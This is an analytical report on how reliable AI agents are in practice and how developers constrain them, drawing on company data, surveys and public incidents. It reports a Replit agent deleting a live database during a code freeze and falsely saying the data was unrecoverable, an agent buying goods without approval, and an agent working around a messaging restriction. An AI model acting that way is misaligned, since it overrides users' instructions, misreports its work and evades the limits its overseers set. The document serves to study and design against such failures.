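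Google's executives have sounded more enthusiastic than its October findings would suggest. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said that month that its models were starting to help build their successors. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in the six weeks between the report and the interview. Agents could also speed up many steps of a project while the slowest step still determines how long it takes. But neither man gave a success rate comparable with the earlier figures.

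### Workplace horizons and benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks these records should change how people read benchmarks. He compares the companies' internal data with METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take humans. He estimates horizons for newer models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, his estimates for matching models are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

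His benchmark-based estimate for the best models as of 1 September is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 9 minutes.

The twelve-minute figure is compatible with agents finishing almost half of tasks that last two to four hours. We can check this by drawing a curve of the kind METR uses through OpenAI's published success rates. We place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

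| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are extrapolated from much longer tasks, so they could be very inaccurate. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This fits his observation that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's work would predict.

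On the October curve, success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling the length lowers the success rate by only about 11 percentage points, while moving from monitoring to serving code lowers it by 54. For length alone to explain the 54-point drop, the serving tasks would have to take people about 39 times as long as the monitoring tasks. A designer at OpenAI could probably predict an agent's success better from the kind of task than from its length.

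A mix of suitable and unsuitable tasks would produce this flat curve and also explain why the 80% horizon is so short at a company with some of the best models.

The size of Naam's gap depends on the success level and on how far he extrapolates. METR's tasks can reliably measure 50% horizons of up to 16 hours, which corresponds to about 3.2 hours at 80% success. That is 16 times Naam's internal figure for OpenAI. Reaching his 133-fold gap requires estimates for newer models beyond the range of METR's tasks. At 50% success, the gap between 16 hours and the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table is about sevenfold.

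The two numbers don't measure the same thing, although even a sevenfold gap would be large if they did. METR's agents get complete instructions, while a researcher's request may assume knowledge of last week's failed experiment and leave the agent to work out what a good result would be. METR also times skilled professionals doing the tasks, whereas OpenAI estimates the time. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, they may be shorter than the times METR would record for the same tasks.

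Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible to do as requested, leaving them out would roughly double the October 80% horizon in the table, from about 16 minutes to 33. That would not be enough to close a 16-fold gap, let alone a 133-fold one.

Naam's criticism is strongest against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of real task that people can safely hand over. In the best known of these, AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, he finds that the horizons at 80% success are more than 110 times as long as those measured inside either company. His criticism is weaker against the benchmark itself, whose limits METR has acknowledged, and he credits METR with trying to improve its tests. The benchmark and the measurements from inside the companies can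 both be right, but designers need the company measurements more. Users of an open-ended product are likely to give even less complete instructions than OpenAI's researchers, who work with agents every day and know what agents need to be told.

### Epoch AI's own work

Changes in delegation matter less when an organisation picks tasks from its own work and tries several models on them. Epoch AI did this with six models for an assessment that Hong published in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The assessment's title includes Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the result can't be explained by the use of old models.

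An employer's standard is demanding and differs from the standards in the companies' records. A draft that needs an hour of corrections fails the employer's standard but may still save its author an afternoon. Epoch AI's result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's researchers being unwilling to give up their agents. The result suggests that the best models of late 2026 still needed a person to finish or correct their work, at least in a small organisation that studies AI. Results might differ for tasks from a law firm or a warehouse.

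### Three public failures

The companies' records cover experts at work. Published accounts of other people using deployed systems mostly describe failures. Three well-known cases involve older models, so they are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 fail. They are more useful for comparing what people had tested with what went wrong.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

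Lemkin had been working with the agent for more than a week, which was a fair test of whether it could write an application. That work didn't show whether the agent would obey a freeze when something looked broken, or what would happen if it disobeyed. A tester could have learned the consequences of disobedience without studying the model, by checking whether the agent had permission to delete live data. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones only after the incident.

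Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the customer's behalf. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without his approval.

OpenAI had tested for this kind of failure. According to the safety document it published when it launched Operator, the agent asked for confirmation roughly nine times in ten in tests of actions that required it. Readers of that figure should have expected unapproved actions sooner or later, unless another safeguard caught them. But the figure was an average over many kinds of action, so a customer couldn't tell from it how the agent would behave when asked only to find something in a shop that had stored his payment details.

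New York City's chatbot for business owners failed in a more repeatable way. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer questions using information from official city web pages. In March 2024, the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot had answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. When ten of the outlet's staff asked whether buildings had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, the chatbot answered no all ten times, although the law forbids landlords to turn tenants away for using vouchers.

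The city had released the chatbot as a pilot, and the mayor, Eric Adams, defended finding its faults through real-world use. Before the launch, staff had not caught an error that ten people in a row could reproduce. A lawyer with a list of fifty common questions would probably have found it in an afternoon. Such a list would not have covered everything business owners might ask, but housing vouchers and tips are not obscure subjects.

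Some companies test a model by deploying it. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes made up its address on the payment service Venmo, so it couldn't receive payments. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects without checking what they cost, and lost money. It also told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A list of test questions about shopkeeping would probably have missed this last failure. Because the customers were employees and the stakes were low, Anthropic could learn about failures that nobody had thought to test for.

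### Why these records give no general failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Incident reports undercount failures and usually omit the number of attempts. Suppose a shopping agent has made 10,000 purchases and the press has reported one that the customer didn't approve. If the press reports every such purchase, the failure rate is one in 10,000. If it reports only one in 100 of them, there were about 100 unapproved purchases, and the rate is about one in 100. The one press report doesn't show which rate is right.

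The cases that reach the press are also unusual. A columnist was trying out Operator, reporters were questioning the city's chatbot, and Lemkin was describing his project in public as he worked. Someone whose agent bought the wrong brand of eggs would probably not have reported it.

Company logs do record attempts, but only those of the company's own users. OpenAI's researchers, for example, are not representative of the public, and the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) explains that OpenAI's use of Codex, its coding agent, is meant to show what people might do if cost, access and training were hardly an obstacle.

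Logs from ordinary customers have a different weakness, which is that they can show what people ask for without showing how often they get it. For example, in a sample of individual Codex users reported by Axios, 25.6% had at least once delegated work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model made those estimates from a random sample of 0.1% of users.

More testing before launch could put an upper limit on the rate of unapproved purchases for one product. If an agent completes n test tasks without an unapproved purchase, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and the tasks must resemble what customers will ask for. A company can collect such tasks more easily for a shopping agent than for a chatbot that accepts any question. The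 result applies only to the version tested, and a new model or a new group of customers may change it.

Logs from an open-ended product also miss failures that users don't notice. If a café owner asked the city's chatbot about tips and believed a wrong answer, the log would show a short, polite conversation with no complaint, just as it would if the answer had been correct.

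## What developers say and what they ship

Developers can limit the harm from failures, even though they can't foresee all of them and their logs may not show them afterwards. They can cut the number of steps an agent takes, remove tools it doesn't need, or have a person approve its work. Each restriction also prevents the model from doing something it could have done.

### Agents already in use

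Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, and another helps engineers sort through software incidents.

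Of these agents, 68% take at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Low limits are attractive because each extra step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one mistake spoils the job, an agent completes 77% of five-step jobs, 60% of ten-step jobs and 8% of fifty-step jobs. Real agents do better than this because they notice and repair some of their mistakes. But a person who checks after five steps also has less to fix when something has gone wrong.

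Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of their agents' steps in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always checks the patient's coverage first, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and automatic tests checked its changes before they reached the real system.

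Asked how their teams check outputs, 74% of survey respondents named human review, 52% a second language model acting as a judge, and 42% fixed rules. Only 31 people answered, and they could name more than one method. In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the answers. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results.

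Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main difficulty. Their survey evidence is that 38% of respondents gave top priority to "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category also includes robustness and scalability, so fewer than 38% may have had reliability in mind. In interviews, seven teams reported that their tests covered too little of the work, and five reported more mistakes as tasks became more complex.

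The sample is biased because it contains only deployed agents, many of them from the researchers' own professional networks. Tight restrictions are common among these agents, but without a comparable set of abandoned projects, we can't tell how much the restrictions contributed to their deployment.

### Interviews from 2026

Later studies found similar caution. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals for its *State of Agent Engineering* report. At the start of 2026, 57% of them had agents in production, and 32% named quality as a top barrier to using them.

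*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies used only assistants that help a programmer write or explain code. Four used agents for bounded jobs, such as reviewing code or reading error logs, and one of these four reported that it now fixed bugs in hours instead of days or weeks. The remaining company had several agents working together under human direction. None of the 12 let AI build complete software from a general goal.

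Four of the companies had experimental agents that could do more than the ones in their normal workflow. One of these companies works under safety regulations. Its experimental agents could go through the ways a product might malfunction, rate how severe each would be and draft a table of requirements, but the company couldn't document the limits of their behaviour as safety work requires. An employee explained that "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". Gans's users also lack this knowledge, but the regulated company needs it before it can use the tool at all.

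In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the 2025 study, though only for agents that write and maintain software. They interviewed 20 builders at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 said they had no trustworthy signal of whether an agent's work was good, even though code is supposed to be the easy case to check. Existing tests sometimes rejected a better solution than the one the test writers had in mind. The same agent could get different scores on two runs, so an engineer couldn't tell whether a lower score was due to a bad change or chance. One interviewee said that public benchmarks lost their value within about three months because developers optimised for them.

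The follow-up survey broadly confirmed these findings, but it asked people to rate statements the researchers had already written. This format makes agreement easy, so the interviews are stronger evidence than the survey's percentages.

### How designers describe the problem

Designers had trouble planning products around AI before chatbots were common. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, traced the trouble to uncertainty about what an AI system can do and the complexity of what it may produce. A designer can draw every screen a customer might see in an ordinary booking form, but not every answer a language model might give. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes the uncertainty as persisting with generative AI, because people involved in a product often don't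 know what the model can do or they expect too much of it.

*Prototyping with Prompts* (2024), a workshop study, shows how this affects a team. Thirteen groups, each with a product manager, an engineer and a designer or user researcher, had about an hour to prototype a tool for writing Instagram marketing. One designer said, "I don't even know where to begin, to be honest." Three of the groups began by giving the model a plain request to see what it would do, because any discussion before that was guesswork.

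In the first five sessions, the researchers gave one detailed example, a beauty product, and most of those teams built a tool for that product instead of a general one. After the researchers added a clothing brand, later teams did better. Anyone who designs for open-ended use faces the same temptation to build for the examples they have, because those few requests are much more vivid than the thousands users will bring.

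The teams also debated how much freedom to give users. A template with boxes for tone, audience and channel would make the input predictable, but it might stifle the creativity the tool was meant to support. One product manager suggested accepting free text and then asking whether anything was missing.

None of the participants had built a generative AI product before. Experience might have spared them some of the confusion, but it doesn't seem to remove the basic difficulty. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) draws on interviews with researchers who build such systems. They found it hard to predict both what users would do and how the model would respond, because a model accepts virtually any input. One said their lab used to start from users' needs and rough sketches, but now typically starts by trying out models and prompts to see what is feasible. *Results-Actionability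 Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 people who develop products with language models, identifies evaluation as a key bottleneck and describes these developers as working without guiding principles.

### Why Apple postponed Siri

Apple faced this problem in public with its voice assistant, Siri. On 10 June 2024, it announced a version that would use a user's personal context, respond to what was on the screen and take actions in apps. A user might ask Siri to find the café a friend had recommended and put it in Saturday's calendar. Siri would then have to search the user's messages, pick the right café and the right Saturday, and make the entry in another app.

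In March 2025, Apple told the blog Daring Fireball that the features would take longer than it had thought. Apple gave no reason in the statement, which TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* reproduces in full. About a week later, Bloomberg reported on an internal meeting where an Apple manager named Walker said the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time (quoted in Willison, 2025). If failures were independent, a user making five requests would have a 33% chance of all five working at the 80% rate, and a 13% chance at the two-thirds rate.

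That June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said Apple had a working first version of the underlying architecture when it made the announcement, and was confident of shipping it by December or, failing that, by spring (Tom's Guide, *Apple WWDC Interview*, 2025). Months of work made it better at searching and able to handle more actions in apps, he said, but its limitations kept it below the quality Apple wanted. In the spring, the company gave up on releasing it and moved to a second architecture. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told The Wall Street Journal that releasing something with an unacceptable error rate would have disappointed customers more than the delay.

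Meanwhile, Apple kept releasing more bounded AI features. Live Translation translates messages and calls, and Call Screening handles incoming calls. The designers of both know what kind of input to expect and what the software should do with it.

Apple presented its new assistant, Siri AI, at its developer conference in June 2026, after agreeing in January to use Google's AI. Mike Rockwell said there that the Siri team had built a working version on top of the old Siri in 2025, the year he took over the team. According to TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026), he said this version didn't deliver the experience they wanted, so they rebuilt Siri from scratch.

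Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September 2026 as a "beta", meaning it was still being tested, and at first only in English, according to Gizmodo. With the user's permission, it can use calendars and email to complete tasks. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it, and that it could answer complex questions in early testing. Apple left it off iPhones and iPads in the European Union. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company blames a dispute with regulators over how to support rival assistants.

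The leaked figure and the executives' interviews both indicate that poor quality caused the 2025 delay, but they are weaker evidence that a jagged frontier caused the poor quality. A success rate of two-thirds to 80% could mean that Siri always failed at certain kinds of request or that it sometimes failed at every kind. Willison suspected that small models running on a phone were harder to make reliable, and Federighi blamed the architecture around the model.

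Apple also delayed a smart home display because its interface depended on the new Siri. The company first planned to release the display in spring 2025, then in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) describes a further delay until later that year.

### Talking characters and generated worlds

Games can tolerate more mistakes than a phone assistant can, since a wrong answer from an innkeeper character rarely affects the player outside the game. But players also look for mistakes, because making a character say something absurd is fun.

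The best-known early experiment was *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure released in 2019, in which the player types any action and a language model continues the story. In April 2021 its developer, Latitude, added a filter to stop sexual content involving children. The filter also flagged innocent stories, including ones that mentioned an "eight-year-old laptop", and the new system let moderators read private stories. Players posted many bad reviews in protest at the filter and the loss of privacy, not the storytelling.

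Even a quite accurate filter can annoy many innocent players. Suppose one message in 1,000 breaks the rules, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of acceptable messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 95 bad ones and 999 acceptable ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags are on messages that break no rules.

Large studios started with more control. Ubisoft showed prototype characters called NEO NPCs in March 2024. Players could talk to them freely, but human writers had given each one a biography and a way of speaking, and the scenes had set goals. The team still found surprises, such as an attractive female character whose replies turned flirtatious until the developers corrected them. In November 2025 Ubisoft presented *Teammates*, an experimental shooter in which players give spoken orders to squadmates. This design is more forgiving because players can phrase an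 order however they like, while the squadmate can do only a limited set of things.

Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader into *Fortnite* in May 2025, with replies written by one of Google's Gemini models and a synthetic version of James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, then filed a complaint that Epic had replaced performers' work without bargaining over it. Better software could have prevented the swearing, but it would not have changed the labour dispute.

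In the martial arts game *Where Winds Meet*, released internationally in November 2025, players can befriend some characters by typing to them. Some players found that they could win a character over by repeating its last words as a question. The designers had made a reward depend on the judgement of a model that tends to be agreeable, when they could have tied it to something the game can check, such as whether the player had returned a stolen sword. A more perceptive model might also have detected the trick. In the comedy game *Suck Up!*, the player is a vampire who has to talk townspeople into inviting him indoors, so the characters' gullibility is part of the joke.

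Even a faultless model wouldn't make the innkeeper interesting. His promise of a horse is worthless if the game has no horses. Players may not know what to say to him, or may not want to put down a controller and type. If nothing in the story depends on the conversation, they have little reason to talk to him twice. A studio has to solve these problems through design, but it could easily think a better model would fix them.

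Some developers have gone further and had a model generate the whole playable world, frame by frame, from the player's actions. Microsoft's demonstration based on *Quake II*, released in April 2025, could use only the last 0.9 seconds of play. Microsoft pointed out that a player could make an enemy vanish by briefly looking at the floor. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced that August, kept its worlds consistent for a few minutes. The vanishing enemy is a failure of the model, which an ordinary game engine avoids by storing every enemy's position. A studio can combine the two by keeping the king's name, the player's gold and the state of every door in ordinary code and using the model only for the innkeeper's words.

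### What each safeguard costs

Narrowing what users can ask makes a product much easier to test. If a marketing tool offers six tones, five audiences and four channels, its designer has 120 combinations to check and can run each one ten times. But a product that accepts only menu choices fails users who need something else, and it loses much of the reason for using a language model. Accepting free text and then asking about missing details keeps more of the freedom but adds a turn. It should also reduce the early guessing that Laban and Hayashi found so damaging.

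Fixed workflows leave the input open but give the model less to do. In the earlier ten-step job, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the whole job 60% of the time. If ordinary software reliably does seven of the steps, that rises to 86%. But the workflow handles only the jobs its designer planned for. Pan and colleagues describe this as deliberately trading capability for control.

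Developers can also restrict the model's access. One team in their study has an agent that investigates software incidents but can't change the live system, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Lyu and colleagues heard about an agent that was told not to broadcast messages and spent nearly an hour finding a way around the restriction. They recommend enforcing serious limits outside the prompt, through permissions and sandboxes, and 81% of their survey respondents rated this effective. However, an agent saves less work if it isn't allowed to act.

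Automatic checks catch mistakes after the model has made them. Suppose a model gets 80% of requests right, and a checker stops 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Of 1,000 requests, 780 answers get through and 97% of those are correct, but 220 requests get no answer. If the checker is a similar language model that stops only half of the wrong answers because it shares many of the first model's weaknesses, 88% of the answers that get through are correct.

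The companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied found that, even with code, tests caught some faults but did not show whether the program did what its users wanted. The insurance agent's developers may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval comes late.

Developers rarely publish measurements of a product with and without a safeguard. Anthropic's January 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* did so for filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical and other weapons. Across 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by about 24%. The result shows that a filter can be effective with modest drawbacks when its target is narrow, but recognising any wrong answer on any subject is a much broader task.

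Human approval has a break-even point too. Suppose a task takes m minutes by hand, checking the model's attempt takes c minutes, and the model is right with probability p. If the checker catches every error and redoes those tasks by hand, the average time is

c + (1 − p)m.

This is less than m only if c < pm. If a task takes ten minutes by hand and the model is right 80% of the time, checking has to take less than eight minutes. Two people interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues said that for some complex or specialised work, writing the code themselves was quicker than checking and debugging the model's. In one of the safety-regulated companies, two people had to evaluate each code review, which roughly doubles c. The formula also assumes that checkers make no mistakes, but readers in the consulting experiment found wrong recommendations more persuasive than right ones.

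People get tired of checking an agent's work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who use coding agents, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees said they skipped the reasoning an agent displayed, or gave up on it, because there was too much. Others set limits beforehand, such as folders the agent must not touch, so that the work would need less of their attention later.

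*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing only the finished output misses errors and testing every possible sequence of actions is impractical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It recommends asking for approval according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. The innkeeper could then chat without supervision but would need the player's confirmation before taking any gold. This focuses supervision on the actions where mistakes do the most harm, provided that somebody has classified the actions correctly. For example, an agent might permanently delete a file because it mistook the file for a copy and treated the deletion as reversible.

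Abstention avoids wrong answers by having the system answer fewer questions. The rail company's assistant could make money by passing its weakest kind of question to staff. But abstention works only as well as the signal that triggers it, and the simple predictors in *PredictaBoard* were of little use when the error limit was strict. Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study take a middle course, in which a second model scores each answer and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Checking the sample takes expert time, but it is the only step that can reveal mistakes in answers that the second model scored highly.

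Telling users what works is easy, but a general warning that covers every answer can't help them decide which ones to check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), researchers asked people to mark which phrases they found helpful in sample notices, such as "Always double-check results before sharing", but people may like a notice without acting on it. Specific guidance has a better record. When Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems by type, most people learned how best to divide the work. A designer can give such guidance only after finding out where the product is weak, and has to revise it whenever the model changes.

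### When the model changes

Many products call a model that another company runs. A team can therefore leave its code, prompts and tools alone and still find that its agent starts to behave differently, which Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, likewise warns that changing the model or prompt can shift failure rates without an obvious change in the code.

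An update can raise a model's average score and still upset users. Suppose a team has 200 test tasks. The old model passes 180, and the new one passes 184 because it fixes 12 failures and breaks 8 tasks that used to work. The score rises by two percentage points, but anyone who relied on those eight tasks now has a worse product.

The team may not know whether the model has improved. If each task ran only once and the two models were equally good, a split of 12 to 8 or wider would occur about half the time, as it would in 20 coin tosses. Running every task five times would help, but would take 1,000 runs for each version. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that even a standard regression test, which checks that old features still work, was too expensive to run after every code change.

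Some teams postpone the problem by keeping the old model. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran the old model alongside the new one because upgrading would have broken existing workflows. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe a company that had to be able to reproduce earlier results, so its contracts with suppliers had to address the continued availability of old versions. The company could control versions by running a model on its own computers, but the models it could run there were less capable than the large commercial ones.

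Expected model updates also influence how teams build, since it is easier to rewrite a prompt than to retrain a model. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models without further training on their own examples. Teams said that such training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it when the underlying model changed.

Workarounds for a weak model can hold back its successor. The studio might have limited the innkeeper to two sentences because an early model rambled, and the limit would stop a better model from telling a good story. A ban on arithmetic can also remain after it is no longer needed, as in Gans's abstention trap. An engineer told Lyu and colleagues that fallbacks written for a weaker model had turned into "shackles" on a stronger one. Another engineer expected shallow workarounds to disappear with new models, but expected fast checks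 and good management of the information an agent receives to remain useful.

About two-thirds of the survey respondents thought it effective to separate lasting parts from temporary ones, but this is easier in hindsight, because doing it perfectly in advance requires knowing which weaknesses the next model won't have. A practical substitute is to record why each workaround exists and write a test that fails without it. When a new model arrives, the team can run that test with the workaround off to see whether the workaround is still necessary.

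### Building ahead of the model or waiting for it

A product may take a year to build, so a team that designs only for what current models can do will launch with a plan that is a year out of date. On METR's measure, frontier models advanced in about three years from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take them many hours. There is a good case, then, for starting on features that current models can't yet support. In the meantime, the team can build the permissions, the tests and the links to other software, most of which will work with whichever model comes next. It can also try each new model on the day of its release, before a competitor that waited has its first tests ready.

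An early release also brings in real requests that testers wouldn't have thought of. Pan and colleagues found that many teams start with their own employees, who accounted for 52% of the deployed agents' main users. Mistakes do less harm there and an expert is usually close by, but employees know the product's purpose better than strangers do, so they will ask less surprising questions.

The case for waiting is that it is hard to predict when a feature will become dependable enough. Suppose a feature fails 25% of the time and the company wants to reduce that to 5%. This takes about 14 months if the failure rate halves every six months, but about 28 months if it halves every year. A product launch planned for the earlier date would then be delayed by more than a year. Headline progress can make the shorter estimate look safer than it is. For example, on the curve drawn through OpenAI's records,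 the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon.

A company that waits loses time and the requests users would have made, and a rival may set people's expectations first. Releasing too early can drive users away, as the parents who saw Dewey's strangest mistakes suggest. The right time to release depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can undo it. A studio can let the innkeeper talk now, keep the gold and the plot in ordinary code, and give him more influence over the story as his test results improve. An assistant that sends email from someone's account is harder to release gradually, because the recipient may read a message before the sender notices the mistake.

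Companies can also build ahead of current capabilities without promising anything. Apple's first architecture was reasonable to develop in 2024. The team could have replaced it quietly when it fell short if Apple had not already shown the features to the public and used them in its marketing. Apple released Siri AI 27 months after that announcement, and it runs on neither the first architecture nor the version the team built on top of the old Siri.
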